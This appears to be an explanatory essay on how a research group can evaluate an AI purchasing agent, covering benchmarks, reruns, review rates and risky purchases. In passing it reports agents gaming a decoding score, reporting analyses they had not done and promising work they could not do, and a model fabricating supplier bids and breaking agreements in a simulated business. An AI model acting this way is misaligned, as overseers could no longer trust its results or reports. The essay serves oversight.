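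A bad method can score higher than a good one. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents converted recordings of brain activity into a standard form, and their score depended partly on how well a program could decode the result. One agent grouped the activity into such long time intervals that much of the detail disappeared, which raised its decoding score above the human expert's. The researchers added a manual review of each agent's steps.

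Evidence that an agent followed a sound procedure can also mislead. *BIABench* (2026) reports three runs of an image-analysis test in which a judge rated the agent's process as sound, with scores from 0.71 to 0.87, but the results scored 0.02 or less. In one run, the agent drew a quality-control image for each of 27 sets of microscope pictures and reported that it had measured 1,609 cell nuclei. The researchers found the error only when they compared its files with the reference answer. In another, the agent promised in its final turn to continue automatically and produce the files, but it never did because an agent cannot work after that turn.

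A reviewer of the process needs to know which faults to look for. *BixBench3* (2026) gives its judge a fixed list of faults, including using a different method from the one required, analysing fewer samples than the task specified, and filling in invented values. The group could write a similar list for purchases, with faults such as comparing prices for different products or counting the same quote twice.

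People also read too much into consistency. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) gave 32 real credit applications to a small language model, five times each, with its random variation switched off. The model returned the same decision and an identical record every time, a perfect score for reproducibility. But it had approved all 32 applications, including 12 that an earlier credit model had denied. Those denials came from a statistical model, not a lender, so they don't prove that the 12 applicants were bad risks, but a system that approves every application isn't assessing the applicants.

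Larger arrangements had a similar fault. When Han had 50 agents pass reports along a chain, one model denied 30 of the 32 applications and another referred 30 for review. Han proposes measuring how evenly the decisions spread over the available options, where zero means every case got the same answer. This would have exposed the system that approved everybody. But a system that decided at random would score high, so a principal still needs some cases with known answers. The research group can put a few plainly bad offers among the good ones and see whether the agent turns them down.

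### What a shop's accounts leave out

Profit seems to avoid these difficulties because it combines prices, waste and sales in one figure. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message.

The shop lost money. Anthropic traces the steepest fall in its value to a large purchase of metal cubes that the agent priced below what it had paid. The accounts show the loss, but somebody had to read the messages to learn that it happened because the agent quoted prices to enthusiastic customers without doing any research. The agent also gave discount codes to employees who asked, although nearly all its customers were employees.

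Other mistakes did not appear in the accounts. A customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs 15 dollars online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. The shop missed a profit of about 85 dollars, minus delivery costs. A profit-and-loss statement doesn't record missed sales, so only comparison with a baseline would show that a sensible shopkeeper could have earned more.

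Profits rose later in the year, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how hard it is to say why. The company had switched to newer models, given the agent better tools, made it check prices and delivery times before quoting, and appointed a second agent as chief executive. After that appointment, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive also tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money despite the chief executive, and gives more credit to the tools and procedures. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had not improved.

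The business also still depended on people. The agents could only make payments through a human, and staff saved them from several bad decisions. In one case, both agents were ready to agree to buy 400 pounds of onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The agents cancelled the deal, so the accounts don't show the mistake or the employee's help.

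A high profit may also come from misconduct. Claude Opus 5 reached a then-record average balance of $11,182 in a simulated vending business, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. While doing so, it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. An auditor would have failed it for breaking the rules, regardless of its balance.

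### Rerunning the task

The group could test whether a bad purchase was a one-off by giving ten fresh copies of the agent the saved request and sellers' offers, with payment disabled, and asking them to choose. If nine pick the same unsuitable licence, the fault lies in the model or the request and will probably recur. If only one does, the original purchase was more likely a chance error.

Repeating a task also shows how much of the result is due to chance. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, scores each model on its average bank balance over five runs of a simulated year. Andon Labs reports an average of 11,182 dollars for Claude Opus 5, with a margin of 2,094 dollars, and 10,937 dollars for the older Claude Opus 4.7, with a margin of 1,181 dollars. The difference of 245 dollars is smaller than either margin, so it is no reason to prefer either model.

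The copies the group reruns may differ from the agent that made the purchase. Han tested four successive releases of Claude Opus, spread over 185 days, on 32 invented financial cases. The second release matched the first on every case, but agreement then fell to 29 of 32. Each changed decision was more cautious than the original. Even a simple credit formula with no randomness changed 23 of 1,937 decisions after Han refitted it with more data. If the group reruns a March purchase in November, it could therefore clear the agent of a mistake it made or blame it for one it didn't make.

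The group can also give the task to a second agent. Suppose each agent misjudges whether a data set is suitable 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent, so when they agree they are right 94 per cent of the time. If they make all the same errors, they always agree and are right only 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's shopkeeper and chief executive agents ran on the same model, and the company found that they shared many weaknesses. A second agent from another provider is a better choice, though it may have learned some of the same errors.

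The comparison should also include running costs. Shi and colleagues found that ranking models by return per dollar of computing gave a different order from ranking them by return alone. Suppose one purchasing agent costs 600 dollars a month to run and turns the 6,000-dollar budget into 40 useful experiments, while another costs 100 dollars and produces 38. The second is cheaper per experiment, at about 161 dollars against 165, but the better choice depends on whether the first agent's two additional experiments are worth 250 dollars each. Ratios can be misleading, because an agent that earns 10 dollars from one cent of computing has a very high rate of return but has achieved little. The group should also count the staff time that each agent needs.

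### What the agent should be trusted with next

The four findings lead to different changes in the next month's arrangements. If the agent overpaid, the group can require quotes from two more sellers. If hours went unused, the group could order in smaller blocks, and if experiments were useless, it could ask researchers to name the type of scan in their requests. Cutting the agent's budget would not fix any of these three problems.

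How much the agent may do without review depends on its track record, and the obvious record to use is the wrong one. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, distinguishes the success rate of an agent's own work from the success rate after somebody has corrected it. If the agent is right a share *r* of the time and reviewers catch and correct a share *c* of its errors, the corrected rate is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*

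In Azevedo's example, *r* is two thirds and *c* is 70 per cent, so the corrected rate is 90 per cent. A principal who sees only the 90 per cent may decide that the agent no longer needs review. If review then stops, success will fall to 67 per cent, because the reviewers' corrections made up the difference. Azevedo calls this effect masking.

Good reviewers can hide a serious decline in an agent's performance. Suppose they correct 90 per cent of errors, and the agent's new version is right 60 per cent of the time, down from 80 per cent for the old one. The agent now makes twice as many mistakes, but the share of decisions that are right after review falls only from 98 to 96 per cent. The onion contract is a small example of this. It didn't show up in the shop's results, but it would count as a failure in a record of the agents' own decisions.

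The uncorrected rate should therefore determine how much autonomy the agent gets, because it is the best estimate of how the agent will perform when nobody corrects it. The corrected rate is still useful for judging whether the arrangement as a whole works. A group can also calculate how much review it needs to reach a given target. With the numbers from Azevedo's example, a group that wants 85 per cent of purchases to be right has to review about 79 per cent of them.

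To measure the uncorrected rate, the group has to keep both the agent's original order and the one that went through, and judge them later. It should do this for a random sample, because staff tend to review the orders that already look doubtful. It should also keep separate records for different kinds of purchase. An agent that gets 120 of 121 purchases right has a success rate of 99 per cent, but if the failure is the 4,000-dollar contract, it has spent only 60 per cent of the money well.

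Azevedo has tested the theory only in simulations that, like the theory, assume reviewers catch a fixed share of errors and agents don't adapt to the reviewers. Tired reviewers will catch a smaller share. The case for keeping the two rates separate follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the simulations.

A track record also goes out of date. Azevedo lets old evidence lose weight over time, so an agent has to keep succeeding to keep its score. Han would instead have an institution reauthorise the agent whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the stored evidence changes materially. Han's approach is probably more useful for the research group. After a change of model, the group should go back to small limits and more frequent checks until the new version has its own record.

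Trust should also fall in proportion to the evidence. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people quickly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error. With the figures used earlier, one failed purchase lowers the probability of good judgement from 50 to 40 per cent, which is little reason to dismiss the agent.

### Room for purchases that may fail

The main objection to judging every expenditure is that it discourages worthwhile risks. Suppose the agent can buy experimental data sets for 400 dollars, each with a one in five chance of saving the group 4,000 dollars of work. Each is worth 800 dollars on average, so the group should want the agent to buy them, even though four out of five will fail. If every failure leads to a complaint, the researchers will tell the agent to stop buying them, or the provider will tune it to buy only what nobody can criticise.

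Judging agents by their losses over a short period favors those that spend little. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* ranks models by the profit of real businesses they set up and run. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses started with 1,000 dollars and lost money. The five run by OpenAI's model ranked first, with an average loss of 89 dollars and no sales. The five run by Anthropic's model made 11 sales and lost about 203 dollars each. An agent that left its 1,000 dollars in the bank would have beaten them all. Some of the spending may have been foolish, but 77 hours is too short to tell a bad investment from one that hasn't paid off yet.

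A better approach is to judge risky purchases together. A good agent's experimental purchases might succeed one time in five, and a careless agent's only one time in twenty, which isn't enough to cover the cost. If the group initially thinks it is equally likely to have either agent, a single failure lowers the probability that it has the good one from 50 to 46 per cent, and ten failures in a row lower it to 15 per cent. Even then the group can't be certain, because the good agent will fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time. The group has to decide in advance which purchases count as experiments, because otherwise someone could call any failed order an experiment afterwards.

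The group can also judge the agent's reasons for each purchase. Before buying, the agent would record what it expects the data to do and how likely that is, and the archive would keep the dated entry so that nobody could rewrite the reasons to fit the result. The group can then check the forecasts against the results. About a fifth of the purchases the agent gave a 20 per cent chance should succeed, and if none of 30 does, its estimates were almost certainly too high. Without that test, an agent that customers reward for good reasons may get better at writing reasons without getting better at choosing purchases.

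Breaking the rules and overpaying are still faults under either method. A successful portfolio doesn't make an unauthorised purchase acceptable, and the experimental nature of a data set doesn't justify an inflated price. The group can check each purchase for compliance and price, and assess output and purpose over the whole portfolio. This works for the small purchases, but the agent signs only 12 of the 4,000-dollar contracts a year, too few for luck to average out. The group will have to judge each of those contracts mainly by the evidence and reasons the agent had when it signed.
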